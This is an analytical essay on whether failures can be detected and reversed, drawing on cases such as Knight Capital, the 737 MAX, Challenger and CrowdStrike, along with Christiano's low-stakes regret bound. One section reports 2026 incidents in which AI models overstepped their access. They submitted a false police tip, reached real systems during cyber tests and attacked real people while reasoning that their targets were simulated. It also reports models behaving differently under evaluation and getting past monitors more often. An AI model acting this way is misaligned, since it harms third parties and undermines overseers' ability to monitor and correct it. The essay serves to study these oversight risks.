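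Knight had written new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning. The software reused a flag, or switch, that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003. That function was still on the servers, but a change in 2005 had disabled the part that counted completed trades so that the router would stop once an order was filled. A technician copied the new software to seven servers and missed the eighth. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, they activated the old function, which kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

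The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

Each part of the response was slow or went wrong.

- Detection could have come before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At 9:30 senior staff saw a large position building up in one account and could not quickly tell where it came from.
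- Decision was slow because Knight had no procedures for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians looked for the cause while the router went on trading.
- Action made things worse. The technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run the old function as well.

The attempted correction raised h(t) before anything lowered it, so a calculation that treats the response as harmless until it succeeds will underestimate the damage.

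The account where the position built up had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight's monitoring tool relied on people watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The position grew by more than $2 million per second on average. No person could have enforced the limit at that speed, but an automatic stop might have kept the loss small.

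Knight had introduced the new software a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. The gradual rollout gave no protection, because the orders that exposed the mistake arrived only when the exchange's programme opened. The SEC also describes an earlier error, in October 2011, when Knight traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

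### The Boeing 737 MAX

Knight had never worked out how quickly its staff would need to respond. Boeing assumed a pilot response time for the 737 MAX and tested that assumption, but the tests left out most of what pilots would face.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and act against it immediately. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this class determined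 how much protection the design needed.

According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing took an "immediate" pilot reaction to mean one in four seconds, in line with the accepted standards of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the congressional committees investigating the aircraft, wrote to colleagues that Boeing officials knew a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be "catastrophic". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator, and that Boeing withheld this from the FAA.

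The simulator tests reproduced how MCAS moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, but not the sensor fault that would cause that movement. In the accidents, that fault also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response.

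On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. About three seconds later, the captain began his first trim correction, which only partly reversed the movement. The crew later appear to have used the switches that disconnect the stabiliser motor. This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft badly out of trim, and Aviation Week explains that the force of the air made the manual wheel hard to turn. When the crew reconnected the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had detected the problem and chosen the prescribed action, but it did not have the expected effect at that stage of the failure.

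A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the previous flight. They disconnected the motor after several activations, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely. This showed that recovery was possible, but not that every crew would manage it. After the first crash, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within 10 seconds. It still projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if nobody fixed the problem. When a slow response is fatal and the fault can recur across a fleet, safety depends more on the slowest crews than on the typical one.

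### Christiano's low-stakes bound

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has mathematically formalized the relation between harm and latency for AI systems that developers keep retraining. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of an AI's decisions matters much, so that people care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than retraining takes. He wanted to separate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good training objective, from the problem of preventing catastrophes.

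The AI makes T decisions, one after another. Let yₜ be what it does at step t, and let aₜ be what an aligned AI, meaning one that acts as people want, would do at that step.

- Uₜ(y) is the expected value of the future if the AI does y at step t and behaves as an aligned AI at every later step.
- ρ is the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs, so it is the most that one decision can cost.
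- k is the retraining latency, counted in decisions. The developer can train on everything up to step t before the AI makes decision t + k.

The low-stakes goal is to keep the total extra loss, compared with an AI that was aligned throughout, on the order of ρk√T. Researchers in online learning, the theory of systems that learn while making decisions, call this extra loss "regret".

The derivation starts by splitting the regret into single decisions. The cost of the decision at step t is Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ), the value of acting well now minus the value of what the AI actually did, with aligned behaviour afterwards in both cases. Doing yₜ and then behaving well from the next step onwards is the same course of events whether one describes it from step t or from step t + 1. Therefore

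Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁)

When we add up the value lost at each of the T decisions, the intermediate values cancel, leaving U₁(a₁) − U_T(y_T). The first term is the value of aligned behaviour throughout, and the second is the value of what actually happened. Their difference is the total regret, which therefore equals the sum of the single-decision losses.

Since each cost is at most ρ, the regret can never exceed ρT. To do better, the AI has to learn. Suppose the developer adjusts the model slightly after each decision, in the direction that would have reduced its cost. This is stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Let s be the size of each adjustment, R the distance from the starting settings to the best fixed settings, and G the steepest slope of the cost. If the cost is a convex function of the settings, which means it is shaped like a bowl with no separate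 hollows to get stuck in, a standard theorem limits the regret to

R²/(2s) + sG²T/2

The first term is the regret from starting in the wrong place, which shrinks as the steps get larger, while the second is the regret from overshooting, which grows. The best compromise is s = R/(G√T), which gives a regret of RG√T. The slope G is proportional to ρ, because doubling the harm a decision can do doubles the slope. With immediate feedback, the regret is therefore of order ρ√T.

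Christiano works through this case, k = 1, and says that a longer delay is basically the same. For convex losses, we can confirm this by having k separate learners take turns, so that each receives the results of its last decision before making another. Each learner makes T/k decisions and has regret of order ρ√(T/k). Their total regret is k times that, or ρ√(kT), which is never more than Christiano's ρk√T.

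The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the AI could do before retraining has any effect, is small compared with the total value at stake. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, the delay is 30 decisions, and the total value at stake is 10,000 units. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is 3,000 times ρ. If one decision can lose at most 0.01 units, the regret stays within 30 units, or 0.3 per cent of the total. If one decision can lose 10 units, the bound is 30,000 units, which is more than the total at stake, so it guarantees nothing.

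When ρk is small, a hundred times as many decisions raises the bound only tenfold, so the bound on average loss per decision falls to a tenth. But k measures latency in decisions, so a faster system has a larger k for the same calendar delay. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a day and learns from them a week later has a k of 7,000. If it makes a million a day with the same delay, k is 7 million.

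The splitting step follows from the definitions and needs no assumption about the shape of the losses. Mathematicians have proved the √T step only for convex losses, and those of neural networks are not convex. Christiano argues that a similar bound should hold anyway, because whatever prevents training from finding the best settings will handicap an aligned model and a misaligned one about equally. The fair comparison is then with the best model that training could find. The argument is plausible, and Christiano says the experiments so far are broadly consistent with it, but it is not a proof. The aligned model used for comparison may also change during training, while the standard theorem compares the learner with fixed settings. Christiano expects similar methods to deal with that.

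The derivation also assumes that the developer can calculate Uₜ. In practice, the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. Christiano therefore settles for a weaker guarantee, that the AI does as well as an aligned one, judged by what could reasonably be expected at the time. If the developer's expectations are consistently wrong in one direction, retraining will reinforce the error, and the bound will not reflect it.

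Christiano assumes two of the other conditions for recoverability. He assumes that no AI can quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources from people, so the means of correction survive. He also assumes that ρ is small, which limits the irreversible harm from any one decision. If one decision can lead to a trap state, from which no sequence of actions leads back to an acceptable one, ρ is roughly as large as everything at stake and the setting is no longer low-stakes. A small ρ is still not enough for safety, since Christiano accepts that things could deteriorate through many small steps that people do not understand.

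In informal notes, awestover considers a harder case, in which a catastrophe requires 100 preconditions, none of them harmful alone. The notes leave open whether each step should count as harmful or whether the whole sequence is a high-stakes failure. Christiano's definition suggests that the setting is high-stakes, because an AI that behaved well after the first 99 steps would not take the last one, so almost all the harm comes from the hundredth step. The bound therefore gives no reassurance about this setting. The practical difficulty is that a developer who estimated ρ from the first 99 decisions would have found it close to zero.

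## Whether a failure can be seen in time

Any delay in discovering a failure leaves less time to correct it. A failure is observable if people can notice and understand it while action still helps. This depends on the monitoring as much as on the failure itself. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so a boiler leaking it is unobservable to a sleeping family unless they have an alarm.

### Four steps from a sign to a response

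Four things have to happen before people respond to a failure, and any of them can go wrong.

- A sign exists. The failure changes something measurable before the harm is done.
- The monitor records it. An instrument, a log or a person is looking in the right place with enough sensitivity.
- Someone attributes it correctly, and does not put it down to noise, bad luck or a harmless fault.
- Someone with the power to act takes it seriously enough to do so.

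The process failed at the third step at Knight Capital because staff generally left the emails about the error unread. It failed at the fourth step at OpenAI, which released the sycophantic update despite its testers' doubts.

If each of the four steps works 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have worked, all four work 41 per cent of the time. A perfect sensor would raise this to only 51 per cent, because people would still misread or dismiss some of what it recorded.

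### How many failures happen before someone catches one

Let q be the probability that all four steps work for a given failure, and suppose for now that each failure has the same independent chance of being caught. Let E be the expected number of failures up to and including the first one caught. One failure always happens. With probability 1 − q the monitor misses it, and everyone is back where they started, with E more failures to expect. Therefore

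E = 1 + (1 − q)E, which gives E = 1/q

If a monitor has an independent probability q of catching each failure, and q is 0.2, the expected number of failures up to and including the first one caught is five. About 11 per cent of the time, the first ten failures all go uncaught. If q is 1, the expected number is one. Even a perfect monitor of failures cannot prevent the first, because it has nothing to detect until that failure happens. One failure is tolerable when it is a chatbot flattering people, but not when it is an accident that kills thousands.

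The assumption of independence usually overstates how quickly a monitor will catch a failure, because monitors have blind spots. Suppose a system has one of two equally likely faults, and the monitor catches 38 per cent of the failures caused by the first and 2 per cent of those caused by the second. Its average is still 20 per cent, but the expected number of failures until one is caught is 2.6 with the first fault and 50 with the second, or about 26 overall instead of five.

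A developer can estimate the monitor's detection rate, q, by planting failures and counting how many it catches. The estimate applies only to the kinds of failure the developer thought to plant. For an unidentified hazard, q is unknown, and if it is very low, the monitor's log will be empty, just as it would be if no failures had occurred.

### Precursors and near misses

People have a chance to prevent the first serious failure only if they see a precursor, a harmless or minor event that signals the failure before it occurs. If ten precursors come first and the monitor catches each with probability 0.2, the chance of catching at least one is 89 per cent. If the serious failure instead comes at random, after ten precursors on average, the chance falls to two-thirds, because the failure sometimes comes after only one or two.

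A precursor is informative only if it shares a cause with the serious failure and comes early enough for people to act. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken an improving rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. That rate mostly counts accidents such as falls, which have little to do with why a distillation tower overflows. Better precursors were available on the unit that exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had overfilled the unit's tower during most earlier start-ups, and that its vent stack had already released flammable material eight times.

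News of a precursor also has to reach the people who need it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to provide one. Pilots and controllers report near misses in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. The reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because a rise in their number may mean more danger or more willingness to report.

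A precursor that appears in time and has the same cause as the failure still does not help if people take it as good news. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint sealed with rubber O-rings. Engineers had been finding eroded rings on recovered boosters since 1981. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through. NASA managers called this a safety factor of three, reasoning that the ring would have sealed until the erosion went three times as deep. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were never designed to erode at all, and that the erosion was "a clue that something was wrong".

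Engineers and managers had also failed to establish that cold made the damage worse. They argued about it the evening before the launch, when very cold weather was forecast, but they compared only the flights that had damaged rings and saw no clear pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage, which made the pattern obvious. Every launch below 65 degrees Fahrenheit had damaged rings, and most of the warmer ones had none.

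The managers' reasoning had some merit, since a near miss is evidence that something stopped the damage. But that evidence is reassuring only if engineers know what stopped the damage and can show that it will work again. NASA did not know why the erosion varied so much from flight to flight, so it had no basis for predicting the worst case.

### Harms that appear years later

When a harm takes decades to appear, even a monitor that catches every case will catch them too late. In 1930 two British factory inspectors, Merewether and Price, reported on 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had scarred lungs, but among those with twenty or more years in the industry, about four in five did. A survey of recent recruits would have suggested that the work was fairly safe. Parliament responded with rules on factory dust, which didn't cover most of the people who installed asbestos. The epidemiologist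 Richard Doll established the link with lung cancer in 1955. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears thirty or more years after exposure. In 1999 Britain banned the last type of asbestos still in use. Two decades later mesothelioma was still killing more than 2,000 people there each year.

The calculation of 1/q needs another term for harms like this. Suppose people suffer the exposure that will make them ill at a rate of λ a year, and the illness appears τ years later. By the time the monitor catches its first case, the expected number of people who are ill or certain to become so is

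1/q + λτ

If 1,000 people a year start work with asbestos, and one in ten will fall ill after 30 years, λτ is 3,000. By the time these people feel ill, it has long been too late to prevent the illness. Raising q from 0.2 to 1 reduces the total only from 3,005 to 3,001. Finding a sign after 15 years instead of 30, perhaps from X-rays or animal tests, would roughly halve the total. For a delayed harm, finding earlier signs therefore helps far more than counting victims more thoroughly.

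Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, caused harm that appeared about two decades later, in the patients' daughters. American doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer compared eight young women who had a rare vaginal cancer with 32 who did not. The mothers of seven of the eight had taken DES during pregnancy, and none of the mothers of the other 32 had. Later that year the US Food and Drug Administration advised against using it in pregnancy. A doctor who had carefully followed every woman taking the drug through her pregnancy would have seen no sign of this cancer, because it developed in the daughters when they were in their teens and early twenties.

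Doctors linked DES to the cancer because the cancer was almost unknown in women so young. About one exposed daughter in a thousand developed it, which stood out against a background rate close to zero. If DES had caused one extra case per thousand of a disease that already affected a hundred in every thousand, the increase from 100 to 101 would have been very hard to notice. The same amount of harm can therefore be easy or hard to detect depending on how common that harm already is.

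A large trial at the University of Chicago reported in 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriage, yet doctors went on prescribing it for another 18 years. The trial did not reveal the cancer risk, but it had already removed the main reason for accepting any risk from the drug.

### Mars Observer

A fault can also develop for many months without doing any harm, then destroy the whole system at once. Mars Observer, a NASA probe that cost $813 million, left Earth in September 1992 and fell silent eleven months later, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Most likely, propellant vapour leaked past a valve throughout the voyage and collected in the feed lines, where fuel and oxidiser met and reacted violently when the probe prepared its engine for arrival. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about projects that allow only one attempt, gives the same explanation.

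Eleven months would have given engineers ample time to study the problem and perhaps change the plan, but no reading revealed it. Controllers had also set the probe to switch off its transmitter during this operation, so they received no data from the failure itself, and the cause remains a best guess.

Mars Observer's propulsion system came from a design for satellites in Earth orbit, which pressurise their tanks soon after launch. Mars Observer waited until it was near Mars, so NASA's good record with the earlier satellites was weak evidence that the system would work after a much longer delay. Engineers could not easily have found the fault on the ground either, because a vacuum chamber does not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

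### Recent incidents with AI systems

AI developers have an advantage that the factory inspectors and NASA lacked, because software can log almost everything a model does. In several incidents in 2026, stored records contained signs of the failure, but nobody looked at them for months.

In October Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms and worked around access restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

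One of the forms was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July the model filled in the form as though it might have information about the case. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company discovered this on 28 September, shut down the testing process responsible, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip and another nine to tell the police. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

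The police had a record too. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found the tip in the website's files, marked as spam, after Anthropic contacted them. The spam filter limited the damage by keeping a false lead away from detectives, but it also left the people best placed to complain unaware of the tip. By contrast, the sycophantic update to ChatGPT came to light within days because people complained.

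Anthropic took longer to find a more serious incident. In July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of model activity for such cases, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff came across it in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four cases and no others as serious.

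The first search found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because of a gap in its coverage and would have missed any other incident in that gap, so 0.75 may be a poor estimate of q. The conditions were also easy for a monitor because, as Anthropic notes, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done.

When a model misbehaves during a test, it is hard for a reviewer to tell whether it would do the same outside the test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But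 it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who accepted its written reasoning would have attributed the attacks to an honest misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Tests are the main source of precursors for AI, so it matters whether models behave the same way in tests and in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse on safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. It is reassuring that these models did better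 in real situations than in tests. But a test score still partly reflects the model's guess about the test, and a different model could guess in a way that makes it look safer than it is.

### Whether models are becoming harder to monitor

AISI uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change, and AISI warned that the foundations of oversight could erode. In December, AISI published measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many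 of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

A common method is to have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while working. The December results show that recent models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what they write when told to. In simulated tests, they also got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

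These results show what models can do, not what they usually do. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that researchers instructed the models to leave out certain reasoning, and that AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The simulated escapes were most successful where protection was weakest, and the monitor caught nearly all of those that needed the most complex actions. A safety argument must still account for these results, because it depends on the monitor working when a model has a reason to avoid it. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.25 from one model to the next, the expected number of failures up to and including the first one caught doubles from two to four, and a developer who relies on last year's measurement will not know that q has fallen.

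Defenders of monitoring reply, with good examples, that it is improving too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape a testing environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after its own incident. It added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access before resuming them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

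If the monitor also blocks each attempt it catches, the expected number of completed failures before the first catch is 1/q − 1. This is four when q is 0.2 but about 0.11 when q is 0.9, so a good enough monitor can usually prevent even the first failure. The blocked attempt then serves as a precursor. However, a developer has to specify what to block, so blocking helps most with hazards already on the list. The classifier would probably not have stopped the false police tip, since Anthropic had deliberately given that model web access and the model was not escaping from anything.

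Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. The evidence does not settle this, partly because the improvements and the deterioration affect different steps. Searching 481 million transcripts instead of 141,000 makes it more likely that someone finds an existing sign. AISI's results concern whether the sign will exist at all, and searching cannot recover reasoning that a model never wrote down. Harmful actions still leave traces, and AISI considers monitoring useful, particularly against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But the institute sees no indication that the deterioration will reverse by itself. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its safeguards "reliably catch"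 behaviour of the kind it disclosed in October.

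## What it means for a harm to be reversible

People use "recovery" to mean restoring what a failure destroyed, but also to mean less, such as stopping the failure or compensating its victims. A developer that claims recovery may therefore seem to promise restoration when its evidence shows only that staff can switch a system off.

### Four kinds of recovery

Suppose a pipe bursts in a flat and water pours into the flat below. The owner can respond in four ways.

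- Stopping the cause: the owner closes a valve and the water stops.
- Removing the defect: a plumber replaces the pipe, so it will not burst again.
- Restoration: builders replaster the neighbour's ceiling, and the room is as it was.
- Compensation: an insurer pays for the family photographs that the water ruined.

A harm is reversible only if what was lost can be restored. Compensation can look like restoration when the lost thing has a market price, because money for a ruined carpet can buy an identical one, but it isn't restoration when the loss is something like photographs, which money can't buy back.

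| Harm | Stopping the cause | Removing the defect | Restoration | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty medical device kills a patient | Switch off the device | Redesign it | Impossible | The family can receive money, but the patient cannot |
| Hunting drives a species to extinction | A ban comes too late for this species | Protect other hunted species | Impossible so far | Pay for conservation elsewhere |
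| A hospital leaks private records | Close the leak | Fix the security flaw | Impossible once strangers have copies | Pay the patients |
| A program deletes a database that has a backup | Stop the program | Correct its code | Possible, except for changes since the backup | Pay for the interruption |
| A program deletes a database that has no backup | Stop the program | Correct its code | Possible only if the data exist somewhere else | Pay for the loss |
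| A developer publishes a model's weights | Take down the download page | Publish a safer version | Nobody can recall the copies | Pay victims of misuse, if they can be found |

The deletion is the same in both databases, but someone had backed up only one of them. The backup can't restore work done after it ran, so if it ran at midnight and the deletion came at six in the evening, eighteen hours of work are lost.

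Data leaks also vary in how reversible they are. A company whose passwords leak can make everyone choose new ones, so the stolen ones no longer work. Patients cannot change their diagnoses, so a leaked medical record stays damaging for as long as anyone cares about its contents.

Extinction is the usual example of a permanent loss, although biologists have tried to reverse it. The last Pyrenean ibex, a Spanish mountain goat, died in 2000. Scientists had saved some of her cells, and in 2003 a clone was born, but it died within minutes because of a lung defect. Even if the clone had lived, it would not have restored the species, because it would have been a single female with no mate of its kind.

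Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because copies work without the developer's help. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. A developer cannot monitor such copies, correct their faults or switch them off.

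A developer that publishes a model permanently loses control of it, but this loss is not necessarily a harm. If the model is a weak translation model, probably nobody suffers. Supporters of open release also point out that outsiders can study a published model and find its faults, which helps developers improve later versions. But the developer has to make a permanent decision before it knows everything users will get the model to do.

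### Degrees of irreversibility

The recoverability condition is useful only if some harms are reversible and others are not. Someone might object that every harm is irreversible, in which case the condition would exclude every activity. Restoring a database, for example, does not give the staff back the afternoon they spent on it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. Someone could also object that every harm is reversible given enough time, money and technology, in which case the condition would exclude no activity.

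Both objections depend on an ambiguity in the word "irreversible". Manson (2007) examined how writers on sustainable development and precaution use the word, and distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. For each sense, Manson asked what kinds of thing it applies to and whether it only describes them or also evaluates them.

Everyday examples show how the three senses differ. Stirring milk into coffee is physically irreversible because the milk will not separate again by itself. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible usually means that no available treatment will restore function, so a new treatment could make the statement false. An economist calls an investment irreversible if the investor cannot get the money back, so building a tunnel is irreversible, while buying a delivery van mostly is not.

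The objection that everything is irreversible relies on something like the thermodynamic sense of the word. Safety arguments need a sense closer to the medical one, in which a harm is reversible if the people available can restore the function that matters with the means they have. This sense also answers the objection that nothing is irreversible, because a treatment that someone may invent in fifty years does not help today's patient.

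Calling a harm reversible still requires a judgement of value. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if whatever people can do is not enough, and someone has to decide what is enough. A widow whose wedding ring is stolen may not accept a replacement of the same weight and design, even if her insurer does. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, separates this concern, that some losses are distinctive or even unique, from the value of keeping options open.

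Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and it varies in at least three ways.

- Cost: restoring a database from a backup may take an hour, while retyping it from paper records may take a year. If restoration costs more than anyone will pay, the loss is permanent in practice.
- Time: a court can free a wrongly convicted prisoner after ten years, but it cannot return the ten years. Even complete restoration leaves the loss suffered in the meantime.
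- Who bears the loss: a company may regard a failure as easily reversible when its customers do most of the repair work.

A developer who claims that a harm is reversible should state what will be restored, who will do it, how long it will take and who will pay, because a reviewer cannot check the claim without these details.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and loads when a computer starts. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The update led Falcon to look for a 21st input when the program had supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

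CrowdStrike's same-day alert, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), gives 05:27 UTC as the time of the corrected file. The company withdrew the faulty version in 78 minutes, and computers that came online afterwards were safe. By then, according to Microsoft, the update had affected 8.5 million devices, which *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports as under 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

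Withdrawing the file did little for a computer that had already crashed. The computer crashed again whenever it started, often before it could download the correction. Usually someone had to go to the machine, start it in a repair mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a long recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing 8.5 million machines by hand would take more than 2 million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people. Some machines recovered after repeated restarts, so the true total was probably lower.

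CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 5 p.m. Pacific time on 29 July, the number of its Windows installations online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the repair was almost complete. It had taken nearly eleven days, about 200 times as long as the 78 minutes it took to withdraw the file. A safety case that gave 78 minutes as the recovery time would have counted only the time taken to stop the cause and left out the time needed to restore the machines.

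The computers were almost completely recoverable, because the crash generally left the data on their disks intact, but much of the disruption to the people who relied on them could not be undone. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta later sued CrowdStrike for losses it put at more than $500 million, but even full compensation would not reverse the harm to passengers who missed weddings and funerals.

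People who had not caused the fault did most of the repair work. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) says that the outage was not a Microsoft incident and describes the company's efforts to get its customers running again. CrowdStrike's own part of the correction took less time and effort.

### Trap states and the point of no return

Mathematicians describe reversibility with a decision process, in which an agent's action in one state determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. Some states are acceptable and others are not. A crashed computer is in an unacceptable state, but it is in a trap state only if no sequence of actions leads back to an acceptable one.

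In control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, the recoverable set contains every state from which some available sequence of actions can still keep the system out of unacceptable states. A system reaches the point of no return when it leaves this set, which can happen well before any harm occurs.

Consider a car driving towards a wall on a road too narrow for it to turn. Let v be its speed, d its distance from the wall, and a the strongest deceleration its brakes can produce. The car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is in the recoverable set only if

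d ≥ v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 30 metres a second, with brakes that can slow it by 7.5 metres a second every second, needs 60 metres to stop. If the driver starts braking 50 metres from a wall, the car will still hit it at about 12 metres a second. For more than two seconds before the impact, the car is undamaged and nobody is hurt, but braking cannot prevent the crash. A monitor that checked only for damage would detect no problem during that time.

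The recoverable set depends on the means of response as well as on the danger. If the driver takes one second to react, the car travels another 30 metres and the limit rises from 60 metres to 90. On ice, where the car can slow by only 1 metre per second each second, the limit rises to 450 metres, not counting reaction time. A driver who does not know about the ice may pass the point of no return while believing there is plenty of room.

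When the number of states is finite and each action has a known result, a computer can find the recoverable set by elimination. It starts with all the acceptable states and removes any state from which every action leads to an unacceptable state or one already removed. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove, and those left form the recoverable set. The method requires a complete list of states and an accurate model of what each action does, and nobody has either for an unidentified hazard.

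Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, studied what traps do to robots that learn by trial and error without anyone resetting them. If ε is the probability of entering a trap at each step, the probability of avoiding all traps for t steps is

(1 − ε)ᵗ

If the risk per step, ε, is one in a thousand, the robot's chance of avoiding traps is about 37 per cent over 1,000 steps and less than 0.01 per cent over 10,000. As long as the risk per step stays above some fixed level, a robot that keeps running is certain to end in a trap eventually. It can avoid traps forever only if the risk falls quickly. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves at every step, the chance of never entering a trap is at least 98 per cent.

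Shaik and Venkataraman tested this in simulation. In one task, a moving point had to pass a region that pulled it inwards with more force than it could exert. A second version had the same layout, but the pull was only 0.8 of the point's maximum force. At the most severe setting, learners without resets almost always got stuck in the first version and never in the second. In another task, a simulated robot arm had to move objects near the edge of a table, and the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent as the margin shrank. With a shelf just below the edge, objects left the table just as often, but the mistake was now reversible and no run ended with the object out of reach.

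The researchers tested whether a state was a trap by saving the simulation and searching for a way back. Finding one proves that the state is recoverable, but the search can miss a way back that exists, so the method may count some recoverable states as traps.

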